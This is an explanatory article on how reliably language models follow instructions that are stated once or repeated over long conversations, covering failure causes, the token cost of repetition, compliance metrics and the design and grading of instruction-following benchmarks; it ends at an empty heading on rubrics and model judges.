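# How reliably language models follow an instruction stated once or repeated, and how post-training changes this

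## Standing instructions and why developers repeat them

A standing instruction to a language model applies to every later answer or action, not just the next one. Suppose a developer builds a customer-service assistant on a language model and, before any customer arrives, gives it two rules: answer in at most two sentences, and never tell users to contact support. A customer then talks to the assistant for 50 turns, a turn being one user message and the model's answer. The developer wrote the rules once and expects them to hold at turn 50 as they did at turn 1. Sometimes they don't, so developers repeat them, in every message or in capital letters.

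The rule about support is typical. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI's April 2025 launch post for a family of models that developers pay to use through a programming interface (an API), sorts instructions into categories based on developers' feedback. Its example of a behaviour to avoid is "Don't ask the user to contact support". Developers probably raised this because a support assistant that sends users to support is not much use.

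### What the model reads at each turn

A model reads text as tokens, which are units such as a word or a piece of a word. This definition comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. All the tokens a model can read when it writes its next answer make up its context, and the maximum size of the context is called the context window. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, describes windows ranging from the low hundreds of thousands of tokens to one million.

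Each message in the context has a role. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the three traditional ones: "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's answers, and "system" for instructions that come first and that the person never sees. That opening message is the system prompt, and it is where the two customer-service rules sit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses one in its own apps to supply the date at the start of every conversation and to encourage habits such as formatting code snippets in Markdown, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. (OpenAI keeps the word "system" for its own messages and calls the application developer's rules "developer" messages. For the customer-service assistant the difference hardly matters.)

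A short piece of code called a chat template joins these messages into one long sequence of tokens. It puts a marker and the role's name before each message and a closing marker after it. At the end, it opens a new assistant message for the model to fill in. When the customer replies, the model receives the whole sequence again with the new message added. At turn 50, the input is the system prompt, 49 earlier exchanges and the latest question, and the model processes all of it to write a two-sentence reply.

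When a model breaks a rule stated at the start of a conversation, the rule is usually still at the top of its input, so "forgot", the word people tend to use, is usually inaccurate. If a question and a short answer together take 100 tokens, 50 turns take about 5,000, which is a twentieth of even a small modern context window.

Nothing in the tokens a model receives marks an instruction as permanent. "Put this refund policy in two sentences" applies once, and "Answer in at most two sentences" in a system prompt applies to every reply, but a customer who writes "keep it short please" at turn 3 could mean the next reply or all later ones. OpenAI leans towards persistence, saying that when it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should assume the earlier context still matters if that is plausible.

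Even when an instruction says "always", it can be unclear whether it applies to every message. OpenAI's prompting guide *Using GPT-4.1* includes a sample system prompt for an invented phone company, NewTelco, which tells the assistant to always greet the user with a set phrase. In the sample conversation, the assistant gives the greeting in its first message but not in its second. Customers would prefer this, but it doesn't quite match the wording of the rule. The same prompt forbids repeating a sample phrase within one conversation, which a model can obey only by checking its new answer against all its earlier ones.

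### Four ways a rule fails

Suppose the assistant writes a five-sentence answer at turn 40. The developer sees a broken rule, but any of four different things could have happened, and repeating the rule makes sense for only some of them.

A model may fail to apply an instruction that is still in its context. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, was given a system prompt telling it to answer only in French. A user then asked in English, turn after turn, for the next chapter of a story. The model kept to French for all eight turns in 25 of 32 conversations (78%) and broke the instruction in the other seven, even though the conversations were short. The model is tiny by late-2026 standards and the sample is small, so the figure is no guide to how a current product would perform.

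Alternatively, a later rule may have overridden the early one, in which case the long answer may be correct. Under the *Model Spec*, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of the same authority if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. Developers have more authority than users. So if the customer asks for a full explanation at turn 39, the two-sentence limit should still apply, but a new developer message allowing longer answers on billing questions should replace it. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*. It also warns that when instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the one closer to the end of the prompt.

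A model can also misunderstand a rule. The *Model Spec* distinguishes this from errors of execution, giving the example of a user who asks the model to tidy the desktop and loses every file on it. In a milder case, a customer-service assistant told never to write "contact support" tells people to ring the helpline instead, or one limited to two sentences packs 120 words into them with semicolons. Following a rule literally can also cause errors. OpenAI notes that a model told to call a tool (an outside program, such as an account lookup) before every reply may invent the inputs when it lacks the real ones. The fix is to add an instruction to ask the user for the missing information.

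Repeating a rule that the model misreads won't help much, but explaining the reason for it might. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* contrasts "NEVER use ellipses" with a version that adds that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Anthropic argues that the model can generalise from the explanation. For the support rule, the developer could add that customers reach the chat from the support page, so sending them back there leaves them stuck.

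Finally, the rule may no longer be in the context at all. OpenAI's API has an `instructions` field for high-level rules, but it covers only the current request. OpenAI cautions that if a developer fills it in only for the first message, then links each later request to the previous response, those rules are missing from the second message on. Long conversations can also lose the rule. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, the product cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant information, and the user may not know which parts were removed. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of rule-following over long conversations, uses a sliding window for histories that exceed a model's limit, which generally means keeping recent text and dropping the oldest. Many systems for long tasks instead use compaction, which replaces old text with a summary that may omit the rule.

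To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to see the exact input the model received at turn 40, which often differs from what the chat window shows. If the rule is missing from that input, sending it again is enough to fix the problem. If the rule is there, is clear and isn't contradicted by anything else, repeating it is at least reasonable to try. In the override case, repetition can do harm, because a copy of the two-sentence limit in every customer message would keep cancelling the developer's own exception for billing.

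### The forms of repetition and what they cost

The most direct way to repeat an instruction is to put the same words in every user message. *DIAL* (2026), a study of ways to steer models, compares this with stating the request only in the first turn. Repetition adds more reading with each turn, because every copy stays in the history and the model rereads the history each time. The two customer-service rules come to roughly 15 tokens. In the system prompt alone, they add 15 × 50 = 750 tokens of reading over the 50-turn conversation. A copy in each user message adds 15 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 19,125 tokens.

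At GPT-4.1's launch price of $2.00 per million input tokens, that is just under four cents. Caching, where the provider charges less for text it has already processed, cut the price of repeated input to $0.50 per million, so the total falls to about one cent if all the earlier text is cached. Few developers would worry about that amount. But real system prompts are much longer than 15 tokens. With 1,000 tokens of rules in every message, the total is 1,275,000 tokens, which costs $2.55 per conversation without caching and about 71 cents with it. The final context would also hold 50,000 tokens of duplicated rules and perhaps 5,000 tokens of actual conversation.

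Deleting each reminder after use stops reminders from accumulating in the conversation. In *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models revise their beliefs over a conversation, one model plays the user and tells a story in instalments. At each turn, the researchers append a message specifying which detail to cover and what style to keep, then delete it after the model replies. With this method, the two customer-service rules would add 750 tokens across 50 turns instead of 19,125. But the application has to manage the deletions, which is more work than pasting a line into a template.

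When a prompt contains a long document, developers who repeat the instructions usually put one copy above the document and one below. OpenAI reports that for GPT-4.1 this worked better than placing them only above or only below, and that a single copy works better above. Anthropic advises putting documents of 20,000 tokens or more near the top of the prompt, with the instructions below them. The two companies disagree about where to put a single copy, and neither gives figures with its advice. The disagreement may well reflect differences between their models. A second copy adds little length relative to a document of that size, so a developer who can't run a test loses little by putting the instructions at both ends.

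A developer or user can also repeat an instruction after a failure, as when the assistant rambles and someone types "two sentences, please". This uses few tokens, but the customer has already had the bad answer, and a person or a program has to notice the failure. Developers can also send reminders on a schedule. Some used to put them in a partly written assistant message for Claude to continue. Newer Claude models reject a request that ends with such a message, and Anthropic now recommends putting the reminders in the user's turn in very long conversations.

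Capitals and words like "CRITICAL" are emphasis more than repetition, but developers use them for the same reason. They add few tokens but can make a model overreact. Anthropic suggests softening "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" to plain wording, because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models and may call the tool when they shouldn't. In its GPT-4.1 guide, OpenAI likewise considers capitals generally unnecessary, but the guide's sample prompt for a coding agent uses many of them and includes the instruction not to stop until the problem is solved three times before the first heading. OpenAI may have written the prompt this way out of habit or because it worked.

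Repeating an instruction also makes a prompt harder to maintain. If the company raises its limit from two sentences to three and someone misses a copy, the prompt contradicts itself. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar, describes a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Single requests contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", which came from different layers of instructions. Claude could generally work out the user's intent, but had to think more to do so.

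Shihipar also writes that earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions, or were more likely to follow those at the end of the context, so Claude Code explained its tools in both the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Anthropic has since deleted the duplicates, and for models like Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 it removed over 80% of the system prompt with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is decent evidence that much of the old text was no longer needed. It is weaker evidence about repetition, because the cut also removed rules and examples, and coding evaluations don't measure how many rules a model follows.

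OpenAI's advice has moved the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that older prompts often over-specified the process because earlier models needed more help staying on track, and that carrying all of that over can add noise. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra follows longer instructions better than its predecessors but can be more sensitive to unclear or conflicting guidance, even pausing work early. An outdated copy of a rule is therefore a bigger problem than it used to be. Anthropic's *为 Claude Fable 5 编写提示*, the Chinese edition of its prompting guide for that model, says that Claude Fable 5 retains instructions well over long, complex tasks. Yet for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic still lists system prompt adherence in chatbots among the topics that need model-specific guidance, and the customer-service company has built a chatbot with a system prompt.

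### Where rule-following comes from

Models acquire their basic abilities in pre-training, where they learn to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model, called a base model, does little besides continue text. In Lambert's example, a base model might follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Given the two customer-service rules, it could similarly add a third.

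Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that answers requests. It usually starts by training the model on instructions paired with good answers, counting only its predictions of the answers. For a conversation with many turns, trainers can count every answer or only the last. Next, people compare two answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict which one people prefer. In the standard version, each answer *i* has a strength *p*ᵢ, and the probability that a person prefers *i* to *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ), so an answer three times as strong as the other should be preferred 75% of the time.

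In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. If a program can check the answers, it can replace the reward model, an approach that Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This works well for the two-sentence limit, because a program can easily count sentences. The support rule is harder to check, because a search for "contact support" would miss an answer that recommends the helpline instead. The reward for that rule would probably have to come from a person or another model.

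For the developer with the 50-turn assistant, the remaining questions are how much repeating the rules raises the share of answers that obey them, and whether post-training can make a model follow a rule just as reliably when it is stated only once.

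## How reliability over a conversation is counted

When a developer says a customer-service assistant obeys its rules 95% of the time, the figure could be the share of rule checks it passes, of answers that break no rule, or of conversations that break no rule. A 50-turn conversation under two rules counts as 100 rule checks, 50 answers or one conversation.

Compliance per instruction is the share of those 100 chances at which the model obeyed the rule. Compliance per answer is stricter, because an answer counts only if it obeys every rule that applies to it. A two-sentence answer that sends the customer to support scores one half on the first measure and zero on the second. Compliance at turn *t* is the share of conversations whose answer at that turn obeys every rule, and plotting it shows whether compliance falls as the conversation goes on. Whole-conversation compliance is the share of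 conversations in which the model never breaks a rule.

Let *a*ₜ be 1 if the answer at turn *t* obeys every rule and 0 if it doesn't. For a conversation of *n* turns, per-answer compliance is (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *n*. Whole-conversation compliance is the product *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ, which is 0 if any answer fails. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test with 500 system prompts and five user turns for each, added an intermediate measure called the session stability rate. This is the number of turns before the first failure, divided by *n*, so a five-turn conversation that first fails at turn five still scores 80%. On the same set of answers, GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of that year, scored 87.1% per instruction and 76.4% per answer, but only 54.4% on session stability.

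### What 99% per turn adds up to

If turns are independent, meaning that a failure at one doesn't change the chance of failure at any other, the probability of a conversation with no failures is the per-turn success rate raised to the power of the number of turns. Over 50 turns, a 99% per-turn rate gives 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, and a 95% rate gives about 8%. For 95% of 50-turn conversations to have no failures, the per-turn rate would need to be about 99.9%. With four rules that fail independently, each followed at 99% of turns, the probability of no failures over 50 turns is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

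Turns in a real conversation probably aren't independent, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input, and a five-sentence answer among them is an example of breaking the rule. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) found that failures tend to follow failures in four open models.

The simplest way to allow for dependence between turns is a chain with two states, obeying and failing. Suppose a model breaks the rule with probability 0.01 on the first turn and after any answer that obeyed it, and returns to obeying with probability 0.40 after an answer that broke it. In the long run, moves from obeying to failing are as frequent as moves back. If π is the long-run share of answers that comply, then 0.01π = 0.40(1 − π), which gives π = 0.40 / 0.41, about 97.6%. The probability that all 50 answers in a conversation comply is 0.99⁵⁰, about 60%, because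 the risk of failure stays at 1% per turn until the first failure. If turns were independent with the same average compliance, the probability would be 0.9756⁵⁰, about 29%.

Both models produce roughly 1.2 bad answers per conversation. In the chain, these fall in 40% of conversations, at about three apiece. With independent turns, they fall in 71% of conversations, at fewer than two apiece. Changing the recovery rate shows the opposite problem:

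| Pattern of failures | Compliance at turn 50 | Average over 50 turns | No failure in 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% slip, 40% recovery | 97.6% | 97.6% | 60.5% |
| 1% slip, 5% recovery | 84.1% | 88.3% | 60.5% |
| 1% slip, no recovery | 60.5% | 78.2% | 60.5% |
| Independent turns at 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 29.1% |

The first and last rows have the same average, and the first three rows have the same unbroken-run figure, so an evaluation should report both measures. Which one matters more depends on the rule. For the two-sentence limit, the average is a fair measure of how annoyed customers will be, but the unbroken-run figure matters more for a rule against revealing other customers' details, because a single failure is enough to cause harm.

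The choice of measure also affects how useful a reminder looks. Resending the two-sentence rule only after a failure can raise the recovery rate, which would improve the average but not change the last column. Including the rule in every message could improve both.

Failures cluster somewhat in the SysBench figures too. If GPT-4o had succeeded on each turn independently with a probability of 76.4%, its session stability would have been about 48%, but Qin and colleagues measured 54.4%. Some system prompts are harder than others, and that alone would concentrate failures in fewer conversations, so the clustering doesn't establish that one failure caused the next.

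### Compliance by chance

Chance compliance is the rate at which a model's answers satisfy a rule it was never given. For example, if a customer asks whether a shop opens on Sundays, a model would probably answer in two sentences or fewer even without a two-sentence limit. Without knowing this rate, we can't tell how much of a 90% score is due to the instruction.

The rate depends heavily on the questions. One rule in the test by Robinette and colleagues forbids the word "hate". Almost any model will obey it when asked for a poem about a happy bird, so the rule is only really tested when the user asks for the opposite of love. Their experiment includes a condition without the instruction, using the same questions and the same kinds of conversation history. The history has to match because a model may write a short answer after 20 short ones even without a rule.

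Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on whole tasks in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which a model handles customer service for an invented shop or airline. The model reads a policy in its system prompt, talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The task succeeds if the final database is correct and the customer received the required information. GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the shop tasks with the policy and 56.8% without it, so common sense accounted for most of its success. The airline's baggage and refund rules are much harder to guess, and GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8% without the policy. GPT-3.5 lost only about one point on the airline tasks, from a score of 10.8%, which suggests that it could barely use the policy even when it had it.

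When a test compares stating a rule once with repeating it, chance compliance largely cancels out of the difference, but it limits how large the difference can be. If 80% of answers would comply with no instruction and stating the rule once raises this to 90%, repeating it can add at most ten points. A developer might then conclude that reminders hardly work, when the test left little room for improvement. Chance compliance is less likely to last through a long conversation. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of complying by luck, all 50 answers would comply in only about one conversation in 200.

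### Sampling error and paired questions

Robinette and colleagues' dataset has 280 test cases for each conversation length, with ten prompts for each of 28 instructions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a compliance rate *p* from *n* independent answers as √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*. With 280 answers and 50% compliance, the standard error is 0.030, so the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. At 95% compliance, the margin is about 2.6 points.

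That margin is probably too small, because the 280 answers come in groups. A model that can't keep the letter "y" out of one answer will likely fail on the other nine prompts for that rule. If all ten answers always agreed, the test would have only 28 independent observations and the margin would be more than 18 points. The true margin is somewhere between 6 and 18 points. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On one reading test with several questions per passage, this made the standard error three times larger.

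The turns of one conversation also form such a group. In the chain with 40% recovery, treating the 50 turns as independent would understate the standard error of the average by nearly half. This kind of mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

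A comparison of one statement with repetition should put the same questions to the model under both conditions. Then the difficulty of each question affects both sides equally, and much of it drops out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. Here is an invented result for 280 questions:

- 126 answers comply under both conditions and 104 fail under both.
- 36 comply only when the developer repeats the rule.
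- 14 comply only when the developer states it once.

Compliance is 50.0% when the instruction is stated once and 57.9% when it is repeated, a gain of 7.9 points. If the researcher treats the two sets of answers as independent, the margin of error on that gain is 8.2 points, so the result could be noise. If both conditions used the same questions, the researcher can instead calculate the margin from the difference on each question. This reduces the margin to 4.9 points, which puts the gain between about 3 and 13 points, and it requires no additional data.

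Even with pairing, a very small test can't reliably detect small differences. In Miller's worked example, a paired comparison needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, assuming no randomness in the answers. Under his assumptions for models whose answers vary, 280 questions with one answer each would reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores helps, up to the point where differences between questions account for most of the remaining error.

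### Small changes in wording

Even a precise compliance rate describes only the prompts in the test. Users of the customer-service assistant will ask for the same thing in hundreds of ways, and the assistant may follow a rule for one phrasing but not for another.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured reliability by extending IFEval, a set of 541 single-turn prompts with formatting rules that a program can check. In a pilot experiment, they varied the length requested from Qwen3-8B from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Compliance fluctuated, and changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" was enough to make many prompts fail.

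Their full benchmark, IFEval++, gives each original prompt nine "cousins", three of each kind. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. The first kind of cousin rephrases the request. The second adds a compatible request as a distractor, such as a blank line between paragraphs, but the grading program still checks only the word count. The third changes the requirement, for example to around 450 words, or moves a fixed requirement to a different task. A language model wrote the cousins, and another model call, with the grading code in its prompt, filtered out faulty ones. The filter caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts in which the researchers had planted errors.

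The score for each group of *k* prompts is all or nothing:

reliable@*k* = 1 if passed(*y*₁) + passed(*y*₂) + … + passed(*y*ₖ) = *k*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *y*ⱼ is the answer to the *j*-th prompt, and passed(*y*ⱼ) is 1 if that answer satisfies the prompt's rules. The benchmark result is the average over the 541 groups. With *k* = 1, only the original prompt counts, so the measure is ordinary accuracy.

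Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. The largest relative drop from accuracy to reliable@10 was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, or about 36 percentage points. GPT-5 did best but still fell from 95.9% to 78.4%. The ranking of the models also changed, with Gemma-3-IT-27B placing 17th among the open models on accuracy but 7th on reliable@10. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the products of late 2026, but the gap between the two measures could easily persist even if both scores are higher.

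GPT-5's 78.4% is higher than the 66% expected if it had a 95.9% chance of success on each of ten independent prompts. Its failures cluster on particular prompts and rules, as they would if some requests were consistently hard for it. Across six of the larger models, reliable@10 was only 3 points lower than accuracy when a title was required, but 41 points lower when the answer had to be entirely in capitals. The gap was 31 points for limits on the number of sentences, the kind of rule the customer-service company uses, and about 25 points for rules against particular words.

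Rephrasing the prompt reduced reliability less than adding distractors or changing the requirements. A system prompt urging the model to follow instructions better didn't help. Sampling several answers and keeping one that passed a check did help, and fine-tuning on similar cousin prompts raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model. But sampling needs a program that can recognise a good answer, and IFEval++ checks only the formatting rules, so a 400-word blog post about sleep can pass even if it is nonsense. The test is also single-turn, so it measures whether a rule holds across different requests but not whether it would still hold at turn 50.

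### Repeated trials of the same task

A model can also fail a prompt that it passed earlier, because it usually picks each token partly at random. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this, pass^*k*, with τ-bench. It is the probability that *k* independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If a model makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With 15 successes in 20 attempts, pass^2 is 105 / 190, or 55%. Pass@*k*, by contrast, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits programming tasks where someone can test ten solutions and keep one that works, but it is less useful for customer service, where a single failed attempt can mishandle a customer's refund.

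Pass^*k* reruns the same prompt with different random choices, whereas reliable@*k* varies the prompt. Dong and colleagues measured both for four open models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 92.1% on accuracy, 85.6% on pass^10 and 71.0% on reliable@10. Qwen3-8B scored 87.6%, 71.0% and 58.8%. In all four models, changing the prompt slightly lowered the score more than running the same prompt ten times, so a developer who tests an assistant by rerunning the same example will probably overestimate its reliability.

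GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the τ-bench shop tasks when given one attempt, but on under 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. The gap between single and repeated success remains large in newer models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, under written policies of roughly 950 to 3,700 words, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3, an open model, averaged about nine points less, at 57.4%, but succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 17.6% of tasks. Models can also fail these tasks without breaking a rule, for example by getting an order number wrong, so the figures don't directly measure instruction-following.

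Because pass^*k* averages over tasks, it can also stay the same when reliability improves on some tasks and falls on others. For example, a reminder could make the assistant dependable on refunds but erratic on billing and leave pass^*k* unchanged. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds paired statistical tests on repeated runs of each task, which detect individual improvements and regressions.

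## How instruction-following tests are designed and graded

A compliance rate depends heavily on the test's design. The designer chooses which rules to test, how many to combine, where in the conversation to put them, who grades the answers, and how to turn the grades into a score.

### Rules that a program can check

Most later tests either build on IFEval or react against it. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) limits IFEval to 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, because human graders are slow and expensive and a model used as a grader can be wrong. Some are instructions a developer might well give, such as a word limit, a reply in a given language, or output in JSON, a format that other software can read. Others are odder, such as a reply with no commas or one entirely in lower case.

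Each type is a template with blanks, so "at most {N} sentences" can become the customer-service company's two-sentence limit. The researchers started each prompt with a plain request such as "write an essay" and appended one to three rules at random. Random combinations can make no sense, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove those prompts and then rephrase the rest. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

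IFEval scores answers in two ways. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which can be unfair. For example, if the rule is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the answer fails because the formatting marks break the match. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the answer: the original, and those made by removing bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The answer passes if any version does.

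Deleting lines is meant to keep openings like "Sure, here it is:" from failing an answer, but it also passes some answers that break the rule. Suppose the customer-service assistant writes "Happy to help!", "Your refund went out on Monday." and "Can I do anything else?" on three separate lines. Strict scoring counts three sentences and fails the answer. Loose scoring drops the greeting, counts two and passes it, though the customer still reads all three. Zhou and colleagues knew about such false passes and treat the loose score as a supplement. In their first results, GPT-4 followed every rule in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

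### Rules the model hasn't practised

By 2025, top scores on IFEval were close to the maximum. OpenAI reported 93.9% for its small reasoning model o3-mini, and GPT-5 later scored slightly higher. People may not do much better. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), a multi-turn test with images and rules checked by a program, the people who wrote the reference answers followed 94% of the instructions at each turn.

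High scores on IFEval's 25 types of rules may partly reflect training on those types. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) point out that developers generate training data aimed at this skill, and that the technical report for one model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes building such data from IFEval's list of rules. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of rules. They collected some of the rules by asking people outside the team what they had tried with models, wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, and kept only those a program could check. They added the rules to requests from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and a person confirmed that each rule made sense with its request.

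GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 instruction types. That's probably right, but IFBench's rules are also harder. One requires two statements for every question throughout the answer, which is more difficult than IFEval's rule against commas, even for a model that has seen neither before. The researchers also trained a model on more of the IFEval types, and its IFEval score changed much more than its IFBench score, which is better evidence of overfitting.

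IFBench scores have since risen a lot. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard of independently run tests, Grok 4.3 ranks first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. But IFBench's 58 types have been public since July 2025, so its scores are now open to the same doubt as IFEval's were.

A newer test suggests that the rules themselves are still hard to follow. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads 54 of the 58 IFBench rule types over conversations of four to ten user messages. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, obeyed every rule in 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Seven open models were also run on IFBench, and each scored about half as well on ComplexIF. The 14 models don't include the newest ones, such as GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon.

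### Where the rule goes in the conversation

In IFEval, the rule and the task are in the same message, so the test doesn't measure whether a model keeps following an instruction in later messages. Many newer tests are called "multi-turn", but the term means quite different things from one test to another.

IFBench has a multi-turn version in which the user asks for something, the assistant answers, and the user then asks for a rewrite that obeys a new rule. The rule is in the latest message, so the model doesn't have to apply one from an earlier turn. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended IFEval prompts to three turns and translated them from English into seven other languages, which gave 4,501 conversations. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical conversation, in which the user makes a simple request, then asks for a new version with a formatting rule, then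 imposes another change. The answer at the third turn must also satisfy the rules from earlier turns.

This is closer to real use, but a fall in compliance by turn three is hard to interpret because either the longer conversation or the added rules could be responsible. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the number of rules and the number of turns separately. Three turns may also be too easy for current models. On *CAPITU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test with the same accumulating design, Gemini 3 Pro completed 95% of conversations without a failure.

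One part of *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a test built at the data company Scale AI, is the closest match to the customer-service developer's problem. The test has 273 conversations of at most ten turns, covering four skills. In the 69 that test "instruction retention", the user gives a rule in the first message and says it applies to the whole conversation. In one, someone organising a children's film festival asks the assistant never to suggest films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, then a few turns later asks for historical films from diverse cultures without mentioning ratings. No later message contradicts the rule, so a model that breaks it can't be following a newer instruction instead.

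This test doesn't cover requests with ambiguous scope, such as "keep it short please", because the user states the scope. It also has only 69 conversations, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of nearly 12 points.

A test can also change the rules during a conversation. *SEQUOR* takes its rules from real conversations and has versions in which the simulated user keeps a rule, adds more or replaces one with another. When rules can be replaced, the grader needs a record of which ones are in force at each turn. Otherwise it will fail a model for exceeding a two-sentence limit that the user had already replaced.

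Wherever the instruction is placed in a conversation, some failures would also have happened in a single message. *TurnWise* (2026) accounts for this by comparing a model's answer at the end of a conversation with its answer to an equivalent single prompt. If a grader prefers the conversational answers less than half the time, the conversation has made the model's answers worse.

### Who writes the earlier answers

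Testing a model's answer at turn 10 of a conversation requires answers for the nine earlier turns. In a scripted history, these are written before the test begins, and the tested model writes only the tenth. MultiChallenge and ComplexIF both use scripted histories. In a live history, the tested model writes every answer, and usually another model plays the user and responds to those answers.

Tests with scripted histories take little compute, since the model writes only one answer per test, and they give every model the same input. This makes them well suited to paired comparisons, because a researcher can change only the number of times the rule appears in a conversation.

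The drawback of a scripted test is that the tested model may copy answers it didn't write. After 39 two-sentence replies by another model, it may keep to two sentences even if the system prompt no longer has much influence on it. If some of those replies run to five sentences, the tested model sees bad examples it might never have produced. A scripted test also can't show a model's own mistakes building up.

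In MultiChallenge, one model planned each conversation, a second played the user and tried to provoke a mistake, and a third, drawn at random from six leading models of 2024, wrote the earlier answers. People then edited the result, changing about a quarter of the text on average. This took 73.6 minutes per conversation, compared with 154.4 minutes to write one from scratch.

Live histories remove this problem but create others. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the simulated user responds to what the assistant wrote, and may reveal a preference gradually or leave before mentioning it. This is realistic, but two models can face different requirements in nominally the same test.

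The model that simulates the user also affects the score. On the shop tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark with a live simulated customer, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 scored 68.0% when GPT-4o played the customer and 73.6% when GPT-4.1 did. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 55.8% and 65.4%, respectively. OpenAI explains that GPT-4.1 follows instructions better than GPT-4o when playing the customer, and that a customer who strays from the script can ruin a task the assistant was handling correctly.

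*PersonaForge* (2026), a study of sessions with AI agents that use tools, found that users explicitly corrected the agent in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions, and argues that a script written in advance therefore isn't enough. But corrections complicate tests of standing instructions. A customer who types "two sentences, please" has repeated the rule, so from then on the conversation no longer tests a rule stated once. A live test is better for estimating what customers will experience, while a scripted test is better for measuring the effect of repetition.

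### One answer under two graders

Suppose a customer asks about an unexpected charge and the assistant replies:

*The second charge of $4.99 is a hold that your bank will release by Friday. If it is still there on Monday, ring our helpline for a refund.*

The first grader is a crude program that counts sentences by splitting the text at every full stop and searches for the phrase "contact support". The second is a model that answers two yes/no questions: is the reply at most two sentences long, and does it avoid sending the customer to support?

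| Rule | Program | Model with questions |
|---|---|---|
| At most two sentences | Fail: counts three, because of the full stop in $4.99 | Pass |
| Never send the customer to support | Pass: the phrase doesn't appear | Fail: the helpline is support |
| Rules obeyed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The graders disagree about both rules and still give the same score. A developer who looked only at totals would think they agreed perfectly.

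The sentence counter is easy to fix by requiring a space or the end of the text after each full stop, although abbreviations like "e.g." are harder to handle. The second check is harder to fix because the program matches words, while the rule is about what the reply tells the customer to do. Adding "helpline" to the banned phrases would catch this reply, but it would also fail "You don't need to ring the helpline", which is what the developer wants customers to hear.

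### Rubrics and model judges

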